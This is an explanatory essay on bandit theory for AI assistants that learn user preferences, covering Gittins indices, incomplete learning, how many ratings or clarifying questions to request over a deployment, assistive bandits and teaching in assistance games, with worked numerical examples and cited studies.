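Villar and colleagues simulated clinical trials with 148 patients and two treatments, which worked for 30% and 50% of patients. A greedy rule gave the better treatment to 78% of patients, the Gittins index to 86%, and a version of the index adapted to the fixed number of patients to 88%. The three rules averaged 67.8, 70.2 and 70.7 successes, compared with 74 if everyone had received the better treatment. Looking ahead therefore added only two or three successes on average. But the greedy rule's results varied much more between runs, with a spread of 12 successes against 7 for the Gittins index, because it sometimes settled early on the worse treatment. For an assistant that serves one person, the bad runs probably matter more than the average, since that person gets only one run.

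In the same simulations, however, trials that followed the index stopped assigning patients to the worse treatment so quickly that only 36% detected the difference between the treatments, compared with 81% of trials that assigned patients at random. Similarly, an assistant that follows the index may serve its user well but leave a log that nobody else can use to confirm what the user prefers.

### How fast the bonus for uncertainty grows

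The extra value that an agent gives an arm because it is uncertain grows very slowly with the horizon. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves this for a fixed number of rounds without discounting, when rewards follow a bell curve with variance 1. If the agent's belief about an arm's average reward has mean ν and variance σ², the index with m rounds left is

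$$\nu + \sqrt{2\sigma^2 \log \beta}, \qquad \text{where } \beta \le \frac{m}{(\log m)^{3/2}}$$

for m of 3 or more. With σ² = 1, the bonus is at most about 1.45 standard deviations at 10 rounds, 2.15 at 100, and 3.43 at 10,000. Making the horizon a thousand times longer raises the upper bound by a factor of less than 2.4. Lattimore also proves a lower bound that, for long horizons, matches the upper one except for a constant factor in β. The slow growth is therefore real, and not just the result of a loose upper bound.

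The bonus falls to about 0.195 with two rounds left and to zero in the last round, when the agent has no later round in which to use what it learns.

Because the upper bound on the bonus grows slowly with the horizon, a rough guess at the horizon is usually good enough when an assistant's deployment is long. Planning for 1,000 tasks instead of 10,000 lowers the bound only from 3.43 to 2.83. Treating each task as the last is a much worse error because it removes the bonus altogether.

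An agent that follows this finite-horizon index also does well by the standard of regret. Lattimore shows that its regret over n rounds is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{\log n}{\Delta_i} + \Delta_i\right),$$

where Δ_i is how much worse arm i is than the best arm. Apart from the constant, this is the best possible rate. This version of the result assumes that the agent starts with no opinion about the arms. An agent that starts with wrong opinions recovers eventually, but it may lose much more along the way.

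Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, finds a similar pattern under discounting. As γ approaches 1, the index of a Gaussian arm approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about it, the value that the arm's true mean falls below with probability γ. A very patient agent should therefore try the uncertain option if the chance that it beats the known one is greater than 1 − γ, which is one divided by the effective horizon. The bonus again grows as the square root of a logarithm, roughly √(2 log(1/(1−γ))).

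At ordinary horizons, this rule can recommend too much experimenting. With γ = 0.99, it would have the agent try anything with more than a 1% chance of being better. For the yes/no style in the table, the true index is 0.87, so the chance has to exceed 13%. Russo explains that noisy rewards make learning slow, and the rule ignores how slow it is compared with the horizon.

### Settling on the worse option

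An agent that follows the index perfectly can still settle on the worse option forever. Economists call this incomplete learning. Once the assistant returns to a known style, its beliefs about the other style stop changing, so it has no reason to try that one again.

Suppose the known style works 60% of the time and the new one would work 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the assistant drops the new style if the first attempt fails, which happens one time in five, and it may also drop it later after a mixed run. The published indices imply that it permanently abandons the better style about 28% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the figure falls to between 6% and 7%. When the assistant abandons the better style, the user loses an average of 0.2 successes per task for as long as the work lasts. Averaged over all users, that loss is about 0.056 per task at γ = 0.9 and 0.013 at γ = 0.99.

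Raising γ reduces this risk, but no γ below 1 removes it. An arm's index is at most the expected reward of its next try multiplied by the effective horizon. After k failures in a row, that expected reward is 1/(k+2), so for any fixed γ, enough failures will push the index below 0.6. Any style that sometimes fails can start with that many failures in a row.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, points out that a shop trying to find which price sells best may never learn it, even if it follows the best discounted policy. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, trace incomplete learning to discounting in a general bandit model. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, find that under general conditions an agent's beliefs settle, though not necessarily on the truth.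 In some of their cases the best policy is to learn everything, so a discounted agent does not always stop learning too soon.

An agent can also get stuck on an option that reveals nothing. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, half of customers buy at a price of 1 under either curve, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which curve is right. A greedy seller may drift to such a price and stay there. They report that Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even the best policy under discounting can do the same. An assistant might get stuck in a similar way on a compromise style that satisfies its user half the time, whichever kind of user it has.

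Harrison and colleagues found that, in the two-curve problem, a seller who avoids uninformative prices learns the right curve exponentially fast. They give two modified greedy policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. The seller can therefore do very well with a small change to a short-sighted rule, without planning far ahead. But this guarantee relies on there being only two possible curves, and people's preferences are seldom that simple.

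Incomplete learning is consistent with the agent's own objective. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty tasks away has a weight of about 0.005, so mistakes on tasks that distant barely reduce the agent's discounted reward. Those mistakes may still matter to a user who is there fifty tasks later. If a designer chose γ for a reason unrelated to the user, such as making training more stable, the assistant may stop learning too soon.

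### Horizons that grow with age

One way to avoid settling forever is to lengthen the agent's effective horizon as it ages. An abandoned arm's index doesn't change while γ is fixed, but it rises as γ increases. After two failures, the new style has an index of 0.38 at γ = 0.9 and 0.57 at γ = 0.99. At some higher γ the index would pass 0.6, and the assistant would try the style again. If that attempt also failed, it would wait longer before the next one.

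*Optimistic Gittins Indices*, by Gutin and Farias, presents an algorithm of this kind that uses an approximate, easier-to-compute index and a discount factor that rises over time. Its simplest version achieves the best possible long-run rate of regret. The agent keeps testing options it has rejected, but rarely enough that the average loss per task from these tests keeps falling.

Whether a growing horizon suits an assistant depends on what its designer knows about the deployment. If the assistant will do exactly two hundred tasks, its horizon should shrink as it works, and a user has little to gain from an experiment on task 199. If each task has the same chance of being the last, a constant γ is correct. A growing horizon makes sense when the longer a relationship has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. A power law has this property, and Lattimore suggests it would be a more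 natural assumption for an unknown horizon than a constant chance of ending, but notes that it makes the analysis much harder. This pattern seems plausible for assistants too, since someone who has used one for a year is probably less likely to leave next week than someone who signed up yesterday.

### Where the index fails

The theorem fails under a fixed end date whenever more than one arm is uncertain. With one uncertain arm and one known arm, as in the 60% example, the index rule remains exactly right. Lattimore gives an example with two rounds and two uncertain arms. The first has an expected reward of 0 and variance 1, and the second has variance 1/2. The index rule picks the second arm if its expected reward is above about 0.082, but the best policy picks it only above about 0.116. Between those values the rule chooses wrongly because it does not account for the first arm providing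 more information, with only one round left to use it. At the lower end of the range, the mistake loses about a tenth of the achievable reward. The range is narrow, though, and in Lattimore's experiments with two arms and short horizons, the index rule and the best policy behaved almost identically.

The Gittins index requires unused arms to stay the same, a condition that fails if preferences change while the assistant isn't testing them. Villar and colleagues describe the usual substitute, the Whittle index, which extends the Gittins index to these "restless" arms. The Whittle index doesn't exist for every such problem and isn't always optimal when it does, but it has come close to optimal in a variety of models.

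Switching costs are also a problem. If changing styles annoys the user, the value of a style depends on which one the assistant used last, so the assistant can't rate each style separately. Even slight annoyance can change the decision. In the four-task example, trying the new style gains only 0.033 in total, so any larger switching cost outweighs the gain.

Related arms are probably the most common difficulty for an assistant. A user who dislikes one formal style will probably dislike another, so a single reaction should change the assistant's view of several styles at once. An index that treats the styles as independent makes the assistant run experiments whose results it could have predicted. Scully and Terenin think the index can still be useful when arms are correlated. They point to Bayesian optimization, in which a program searches for the best setting of a system and neighboring settings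 give similar results. The index isn't optimal there, but it performs very well in practice.

The theorem assumes that playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. Asking the user a question departs furthest from this assumption, because the question's only benefit is what it reveals about the other arms. Suppose that exactly one of ten styles suits the user and that all ten are equally likely. An assistant that tries them in turn wastes 4.5 tasks on average before it finds the right one. If it first asks a question that rules out five styles, the average falls to 3, counting the question itself as one wasted task. But if the assistant treated the question as another arm, it would never ask, because the question brings no reward itself and its index would be negative at every γ.

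The Gittins index can fail even for a question about a single style, because the assistant can always skip the question and write the draft anyway. Scully and Terenin explain that the index gives the best policy when an agent must inspect an option before taking it, but not when inspection is optional. To decide whether a question is worth asking, an assistant therefore has to consider its options together.

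## Working out how many questions to ask over a deployment

In the two-style example, the assistant can learn what the user wants from one truthful answer. When neither style works every time, the assistant may need many ratings to learn which is better, and each rating takes some of the user's time. The number of ratings worth asking for depends largely on how many tasks will benefit.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues study a bandit problem of this kind in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023). On each task the agent chooses an arm, then decides whether to incur a cost c to see the reward. If it declines, it still earns the reward but learns nothing. One of their examples is a chatbot whose replies only a human can assess. The agent's total loss over T tasks is its regret plus c for each reward it observes.

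### The worst-case rule

Over n rated tasks, a good bandit method has regret of at most K√n, where K is a constant, so it loses at most K/√n per task on average. The square root comes from noise in the ratings. The error in an average of n ratings shrinks as 1/√n, so the agent may miss a gap of about that size between two arms but will rarely miss a much larger one.

Suppose the agent stops asking after n ratings and does no worse per task from then on. Its total loss is then at most

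$$cn + \frac{KT}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

More ratings raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where c = KT/(2n^(3/2)), so

$$n = \left(\frac{KT}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With K = 1 and c = 1, the agent should ask for about 3 ratings in 10 tasks, 14 in 100, 63 in 1,000 and 292 in 10,000. The share of tasks with a rating therefore falls from 29% to 3%. If each rating costs eight times as much, the agent should ask for a quarter as many.

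At the best n, the total loss is 3cn, which is proportional to c^(1/3) T^(2/3). Tucker and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their proof uses a set of coins, one of which is biased toward heads by about (c/T)^(1/3). Finding that coin takes on the order of (T/c)^(2/3) ratings, which together add about c^(1/3) T^(2/3) to the loss, and failing to find it adds about as much. The proof needs more than six coins, but Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove a bound of the same order for as few as two arms.

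When rewards are free to see, the worst-case loss grows only as √T. Krueger and colleagues explain that in an ordinary bandit problem, an agent comparing two nearly equal arms loses only the small gap between them on each try. When rewards are not free to see, the agent loses at least c each time it observes one, however small the gap.

Some gaps are therefore too small to be worth finding. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) analyzes an agent that incurs a penalty c for each pull and then makes one final choice between two arms. If the gap is below (σ²c)^(1/3), where σ² is the variance of the noise, no sampling method can guarantee less than half the loss of a coin toss. If T tasks depend on the final choice, the penalty per task is c/T, and the threshold becomes (σ²c/T)^(1/3), which has the same form as the bias in Tucker and colleagues' proof. An assistant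 with 10,000 tasks ahead and c = 1 has little reason to find out which of two styles is better if they differ by a few percentage points.

The rule is more useful for working out how the number of ratings should grow than for setting the number itself, because K is hard to determine. With two arms and 10,000 tasks, the cautious formula Tucker and colleagues used in their experiments makes K about 37, which raises the number of ratings from 292 to about 3,200. This fixed-number method did poorly when Schur and colleagues tested it, probably because it kept requesting ratings for too long.

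### The average-case rule and the patient horizon

The worst case assumes that the gap has the most awkward size possible. If the designer instead has a smooth prior over the gap, with no special concentration near zero, very small gaps are unlikely. After n ratings, the agent is likely to choose wrongly only if the gap is smaller than about 1/√n. The chance of such a small gap is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the loss per task if the agent gets it wrong. The expected loss per later task is the product of the two, which falls as 1/n. The total is then about

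$$cn + \frac{aT}{n}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } n = \sqrt{\frac{aT}{c}},$$

where a depends on the noise and the prior.

Suppose an assistant has a style that satisfies the user half the time, and a new style whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It uses the new style for n rated tasks, then keeps whichever style looks better. Knowing the new style's success rate would be worth 1/8 per task on average. If n is odd, the assistant's average gain per later task is exactly 1/(8(n+2)) less than that. An even n is never better than the odd number just below it. The table gives the best n when each rating counts as a loss of 1, alongside the n given by the worst-case rule with K = 1.

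| Tasks | Ratings, worst-case rule | Share of tasks | Ratings, average-case example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 29% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 14 | 14% | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 6% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 292 | 3% | 31 | 0.3% |

Much of the difference between the two rules comes from setting K to 1. In this example K is about 0.085. With that value, the worst-case rule would give about 57 ratings for 10,000 tasks, less than twice the average-case number.

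Medical statisticians found the square-root rule while working out how large a clinical trial should be. A larger trial makes it more likely that later patients get the better treatment, but leaves fewer later patients to benefit. The total number of patients, inside and outside the trial, is called the patient horizon. Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton both published models based on it in 1963. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) describes Anscombe's version, in which half the trial's patients receive each treatment. After each pair of results, the doctors decide whether to continue the trial or give all remaining patients the treatment that looks better.

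Anscombe's trial has no fixed size. *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis* (Cheng, Su and Berry, 2003) studies trials that run in stages, with no results available until a stage ends. With two stages, the best size for the first is on the order of √N, where N is the patient horizon. With three stages and one treatment already well understood, the best size for the first is on the order of the cube root of N in the paper's numerical results. An assistant that can review its ratings partway through can likewise start with a smaller batch.

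Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) extended the square-root rule to many other kinds of outcome. They also showed that it holds when there is no fixed end and the designer discounts later patients by a factor λ, with the effective horizon, 1/(1−λ), replacing N. Their first example matches the one in the table, but with nothing deducted for seeing a result. For 100 patients, the best trial includes 9, and their formula gives 10. Deducting 1 per rating cuts the best number from 9 to 1.

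Moderate errors in the number of ratings do little harm. Under the average-case formula, asking for twice or half the best number raises the total loss by only a quarter. In a vaccine example with 108,000 children, Stallard and colleagues' formula gave a trial size about 900 above the true optimum of 4,747, but this raised expected infections only from 416.9 to 417.4.

Because the best number of questions grows as the square root of the deployment length T, misjudging T by a factor of four raises the loss by a quarter. Misjudging it by a factor of a hundred makes the loss about five times as large. Upton and Lee (1976), in *Importance of Patient Horizon in Sequential-Analysis of Binomial Clinical-Trials*, compared two schemes for assigning patients to treatments and found that misjudging the horizon mattered much more than the choice of scheme. If the deployment length is unknown, a designer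 can start with a guess and double it whenever the assistant outlasts it. Tucker and colleagues tried this on data from Yahoo's front page, and the doubling did not hurt any of the methods they tested.

### Why the questions come first

Schur and colleagues prove a more general version of Krueger and colleagues' argument that an agent should ask first and then stop. However a policy spreads out its questions, there is another with the same expected loss that asks all its questions first and then uses a single arm for every remaining task.

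They show how to build the second policy by simulating the first. Whenever the simulated policy asks for a rating, the agent takes that action for real and feeds the rating back into the simulation. Whenever the simulated policy acts without asking, the agent only records the chosen arm. At the end, the agent picks one recorded arm at random and uses it for all the remaining tasks. Its expected reward on those tasks equals the average for the recorded arms, and it asks for the same ratings as the simulated policy. The agent need not fix the number of questions in advance, because the simulated policy can respond to the answers.

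The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewards don't change over time, so the result fails if preferences drift. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) compares a stable environment with one in which an adversary sets the rewards. In the stable one, the agent can become confident enough to ask only rarely, and its loss grows roughly as the logarithm of T. Against an adversary, it has to keep asking, and its loss grows as T^(2/3). The paper gives methods that achieve roughly these rates without being told which environment they are in. Most users' preferences are probably closer to the stable case, but an assistant that never asks again can't notice if they change.

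The second assumption is that the agent learns nothing from tasks where it asks no questions, which is false whenever users react openly to its drafts.

New kinds of task are another reason to ask later. In the Yahoo test, the agent chose articles for different readers and decided each time whether to accept a penalty to see the result. One of Tucker and colleagues' methods asked mainly when the combination of reader and article was informative. It did about as well as a model fitted to all the data without any penalty.

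Within the first phase, the agent can stop early if the answers are clear. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) shows that if one arm is better than all the others, the number of questions only has to grow as the logarithm of T. If two arms tie for best, an agent that tries to be sure of the best arm needs more questions, although the extra ones gain it nothing. Tucker and colleagues avoid these extra questions by having the agent stop once no other arm could plausibly be better by more than a set amount, which is about 0.21 for two arms, 10,000 tasks and c = 1. Without this stopping rule, their method did much worse when the arms were nearly equal.

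### Why looking one question ahead stops too soon

An assistant can stop asking too early if it requests another rating only when that rating alone is worth more than c. In the example with the new style, it would stop after one rating, however many tasks remain, because the second rating has no value on its own. If the first rating is a success, the new style's expected success rate rises to 2/3. A failure on the next rating would only bring it back to 1/2, level with the known style, so the assistant would have no reason to switch. If the first rating is a failure, a success on the next would likewise only bring the styles level.

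With 10,000 tasks, an assistant that stops after one rating gains an average of 832 over using the known style throughout, after subtracting the cost of the rating. One that asks for 31 ratings gains 1,177. Krueger and colleagues note more generally that one more answer rarely changes which arm looks best, so a greedy agent undervalues it and stops asking too early. The Gittins index does account for several tries at once, but they point out that no index can solve this problem, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third.

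Their alternative, the mind-changing cost heuristic, considers a run of questions. The agent estimates m, the number of ratings in a row that it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. It also estimates R, the loss it should expect over the remaining tasks if it settled on the current best arm now. It asks for another rating if

$$c\,m < \alpha R,$$

where α is a number the designer sets. In the example, after one success with 10,000 tasks ahead, m is 1 and R is about 417. With α = 0.1, the right side is about 42, so the assistant keeps asking.

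Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with c = 2 and six arms, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time, one 50%, and the other four 40%. Always using the second-best arm would lose 2,000, the cost of 1,000 ratings. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret than a method that stopped asking after a preset number of rounds. It also depended much less on the choice of α than the other method did on its stopping time, which matters because a designer rarely knows the best stopping time in advance. In a separate comparison with other methods at costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic was never quite the best, but its performance was more consistent across the two costs.

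Tucker and colleagues later found that the heuristic stops asking earlier than their own methods and more often settles on the wrong arm. A wrong choice does little harm when the arms are close in value or the deployment is short, but more when the gap is wide or many tasks remain. Their supplementary material shows that the heuristic outperforms two of their methods when ratings are expensive and does worse than them when ratings are cheap.

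When the agent faces many different situations, it also has to decide where to ask. Krueger and colleagues propose rating each action in each situation up to

$$N = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}$$

times, where E is the number of episodes remaining, VOI is the value per episode of knowing that action's reward exactly, and k sets how eager the agent is to ask. Multiplying by E counts the benefit to all the later episodes. N does not have to grow in proportion to E, because VOI shrinks as the agent learns. If VOI falls as 1/n and the agent recalculates it after every answer, the formula leads back to the square-root rule.

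In one test environment, the agent had to pass through most states whatever it did, so knowing their rewards could not improve its choices. Methods based on this formula did well there because they didn't ask about those states. In another environment, these methods asked too often and did worse than a method that simulated different numbers of questions and chose the best number.

Some ratings also cost more than others. Schur and colleagues note that a person can judge a short factual reply quickly, while a long legal argument may need an expert. If the two are related, the agent can learn about the legal argument from ratings of the factual reply. In a simulation where such a relationship existed, the loss of their cost-aware method barely changed as the highest rating cost rose, while the losses of the other methods increased. An assistant could learn how formal a user wants a long report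 to be by asking about a one-paragraph email, provided the user wants the same style in both.

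## Allowing for a person who is still learning or teaching

People often can't say what they want until they have tried it. Someone who has never received a report in a formal style may not know whether it would suit them, so the assistant learns little by asking. They learn from seeing the assistant's work, and the assistant learns from what they request next. How each should act depends partly on how long they will work together.

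### Helping someone who is still finding out

Chan and colleagues call their model of this situation the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they brought.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which may or may not be the one the person suggested.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

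Suppose the arms are writing styles. The person requests a style, the assistant writes in that style or another, and only the person knows whether the result was good. The assistant has to infer this from later requests.

Helping is easy if the person already knows what they want. Suppose their suggestions don't depend on earlier rounds and name the best arm more often than any other. The robot can simply pull the arm they have suggested most often. Its expected regret, over any number of rounds, is then at most

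$$\sum_{i \ne *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2},$$

where f_i is the probability that the person suggests arm i, and f_* is the probability for the best arm. If one style satisfies the person 80% of the time and another 60%, and they request the better one nine times in ten, the total loss is at most half a task. If they request it only six times in ten, the limit is about ten tasks. Neither figure grows with the length of the deployment, so the robot has little reason to plan ahead.

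Helping a learner is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit problem, in which regret has to grow at least logarithmically. The robot has no more information about the rewards than a player who sees them directly, and it usually has less.

Copying the most frequent suggestion can also fail badly. Suppose the person usually suggests the style with the best record and occasionally tries something else. A few early failures may give the better style a poor record, so the person mostly suggests the worse one. The robot then overrides their occasional requests for the better style, and they never get the experience that would change their mind. Chan and colleagues prove a result for a simpler case, in which the person always suggests whatever looks best. If the person and the robot both choose an arm of known value in the same round, they choose it forever, even if the other arm is better.

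That person could also get stuck without a robot, but a robot that allowed for learning could have prevented it. It would occasionally pull every arm, doing so less often over time, and otherwise pull the arm the person had suggested most often. Chan and colleagues show that the average regret per round then falls to zero, provided the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

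### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

A person who plays "win-stay-lose-shift" suggests the same style again after a success and a different one after a failure. This works poorly for someone working alone. With two styles that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, they leave the better style after one task in five and the worse style after two in five. However long they continue, they spend about a third of their time on the worse style, so over two hundred tasks they have about 13 fewer successes than if they always used the better one.

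The same person can do as well as anyone could when paired with a robot that knows how they choose. They suggest the arm the robot just pulled if it succeeded, and a different arm if it failed. The robot can therefore infer the last reward from each suggestion and follow the best bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each type of learner. With its help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone. The table shows how much reward the robot added over the 50 rounds when it modeled the person's learning correctly and when it assumed the person already knew the best arm.

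| How the person learns | Correct model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best record so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible-limit rule, which favors uncertain arms | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who follows the Gittins index has almost nothing to gain from help, and the small loss comes from the robot's imperfect training. Most of the others did worse with help from a robot that ignored their learning than with no help.

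A designer rarely knows how a particular person learns. The robot trained for the first type of learner in the table also improved results for the next three, so it may be a reasonable default. The robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift learners made the first type worse off.

A person is easier to help when their early suggestions reveal more about the best arm. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can't reliably find the best arm unless the suggestions carry enough information about it. In their simulations, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (a correlation of −0.82). People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

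### When to explore on someone's behalf

In another version of the model, the robot moves first in each round, either pulling an arm itself or letting the person pull one. It learns what the person would choose only by letting them act. The trained robots developed a three-stage strategy. They first explored, pulling all the arms about equally often so that the person could judge each one. They then observed the person's choices, and finally exploited this information by pulling the arm that seemed best. Robots trained with a person who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

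A robot with only a few rounds left should skip it too. Take the earlier example of a known style that works 60% of the time and an untried one. The person expects the new style to work half the time, so they would never choose it themselves. If the robot uses it once, that round brings 0.1 less on average. Half the time the attempt succeeds, the person's estimate rises to 2/3, and they choose the new style when the robot next lets them act. Otherwise they go back to the known style. If the robot then keeps whatever they chose, each later round brings an average of

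$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 0.633,$$

which is 0.033 more than the known style. With T rounds left, exploring once pays if

$$0.033\,(T-1) > 0.1, \quad \text{which means} \quad T > 4.$$

Exploring breaks even with four rounds left and is a net loss with fewer. If the work has no fixed end, exploring is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above 0.75. Longer deployments justify more exploration. Two exploratory attempts are best with 11 to 33 rounds left, and four are best with 50.

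A robot that counts only the current round would never explore for this person. Because the person doesn't explore either, they would never find out about the new style.

Chan himself suggested in 2026 that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He still thought it important to allow for people who are learning what they like. But he noted that the work avoids the practical difficulty of modeling how they learn, and that tests with real people would have made it stronger. The simulated people follow standard bandit rules, and pulling an arm never changes the value of later pulls. The three stages are a plausible pattern for a real assistant, but how many rounds to spend on each depends heavily on how the person learns.

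### When teaching pays

A person who does know what they want can either do what is best for the current task or do something slightly worse that teaches the assistant more. The second option is worthwhile only if the assistant will use what it learns enough to make up for the loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

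Someone who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. But making one of each tells the robot that the person values the two items about equally, so it makes 50 of each. Take a person who slightly prefers staples. Making one of each loses them 1 − 2θ on their own turn. It gains them 50 − 90(1 − θ), or 90θ − 40, on the robot's turn. Teaching therefore pays if

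$$90\theta - 40 > 1 - 2\theta, \quad \text{which means} \quad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this result to show that an expert who simply does the task well is not always the best teacher.

The robot's single turn is so productive that the effect of deployment length is hard to see. Suppose it instead does N tasks, each one-fiftieth of the size, and in each task makes either 1.8 of one item or 1 of each. The gain from the lesson is then 1.8θ − 0.8 per task, and the person should teach if N times this gain is greater than 1 − 2θ. An assistant deciding whether to ask a question applies the same test, but here the person gives up reward to inform the assistant.

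| θ | Loss from teaching | Gain per later task | Fewest later tasks that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.082 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 11 |
| 0.445 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 111 |

If the assistant forgets everything after three tasks, only the first two people in the table should teach it. The assistant also can't interpret a lesson correctly unless it knows how long the person expects the lesson to be useful. One of each means that θ is between 0.474 and 0.526 if the person expects one later task, and between 0.446 and 0.554 if they expect fifty.

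Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a map for half the time, then the robot acts alone. A person who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who was teaching also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, teaching led to lower regret.

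Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, found that the horizon also affects what a person should say. Their speaker is guiding a listener who gathers mushrooms. An instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", says which mushroom to pick. A description, such as "blue ones are bad", gives the value of a feature. If the listener will make H choices, the speaker should judge each possible remark by

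$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}},$$

where U_present is how much reward the listener can expect from the mushrooms in front of them, and U_future is the average over other patches they might meet. Instructions are best for one choice, while descriptions are best for many. At a long enough horizon, the simulated speaker described green mushrooms even when there were none in sight, because that was the most useful thing to know elsewhere. In an experiment, this model predicted how people chose what to say.

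People who use an assistant probably adapt in a similar way. Someone who expects it to forget them has little reason to explain their general taste and will just say what to do now. The assistant then learns less from their instructions about what they want, which could make a longer horizon seem to offer it no benefit. Sumers and colleagues recommend that the listener estimate the speaker's horizon and preferences together, because assuming the wrong horizon can lead to wrong conclusions about the preferences.

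### When the lesson costs nothing

If a person can signal their goal without giving up any reward, the number of later tasks no longer matters. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify a group of assistance games in which one such signal is enough for the assistant to learn the goal.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1.

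Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring the robot will learn too little from this move, because side is the only good move for the first shape but also one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of b, it now gives it 2b/(1+b). With b = 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. If b is below 1/3, the person can't get the first shape whatever they do.

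If a robot expects the person to be teaching and sees them put their block on the side, it infers that they want the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have left no doubt by putting the block on top. This inference works for any b above zero. Someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by signaling it, because both moves are equally good for them. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot corrigible because the person can always steer it to the right shape, whatever it believed at the start.

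They prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result over the whole game if each goal has its own signal, which no one with another goal would use, and no signal loses any reward. The robot then has to plan for uncertainty only one step ahead, because none remains after that step. But giving each goal its own signal means there can't be more goals than actions, so a person with three possible moves can't single out one of four goals in one step. The proof also assumes an almost perfectly rational person. In the block example, if the robot starts out nearly sure of the wrong shape and the person expects it to act firmly on its beliefs, signaling has only a tiny advantage, and someone who makes even occasional mistakes may not signal reliably.

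Correcting an assistant can also take very little effort. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that chooses between asking a question and offering a draft for correction. It simulates the user's response to each, then picks the option with the greater benefit after accounting for the effort involved. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit. In household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so real people may find corrections more tiresome.

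### Repeated games with changing preferences

In the repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person's preference may change every round. The person sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Both then see the reward, which the assistant never sees in the assistive bandit. The person knows what they want, but the two players have yet to agree on what each action means.

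They are compared with the best pair of fixed rules, one that tells the person how to act for each preference and one that tells the assistant how to respond to each action. This pair is hard to find because there are so many possible pairs, about 30 billion with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player.

Fast methods can still guarantee the 63% share (exactly 1 − 1/e) because the assistant's responses have diminishing returns. A new response helps only when it suits the current preference better than every response already available, which happens less often as the set grows. Fast methods cannot guarantee a larger share, assuming RP and NP differ. If they were the same, randomized programs could quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The limit applies to the worst case, and many everyday preferences may be much easier.

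A shared code slows the growth of regret from T^(3/4) to √T because, whenever the person changes how they signal, they can use it to spell out the new rule through a series of actions. Without a code, the assistant has to find good responses again by trial and error. Halving the regret per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds without the code, but only four times as many with it.

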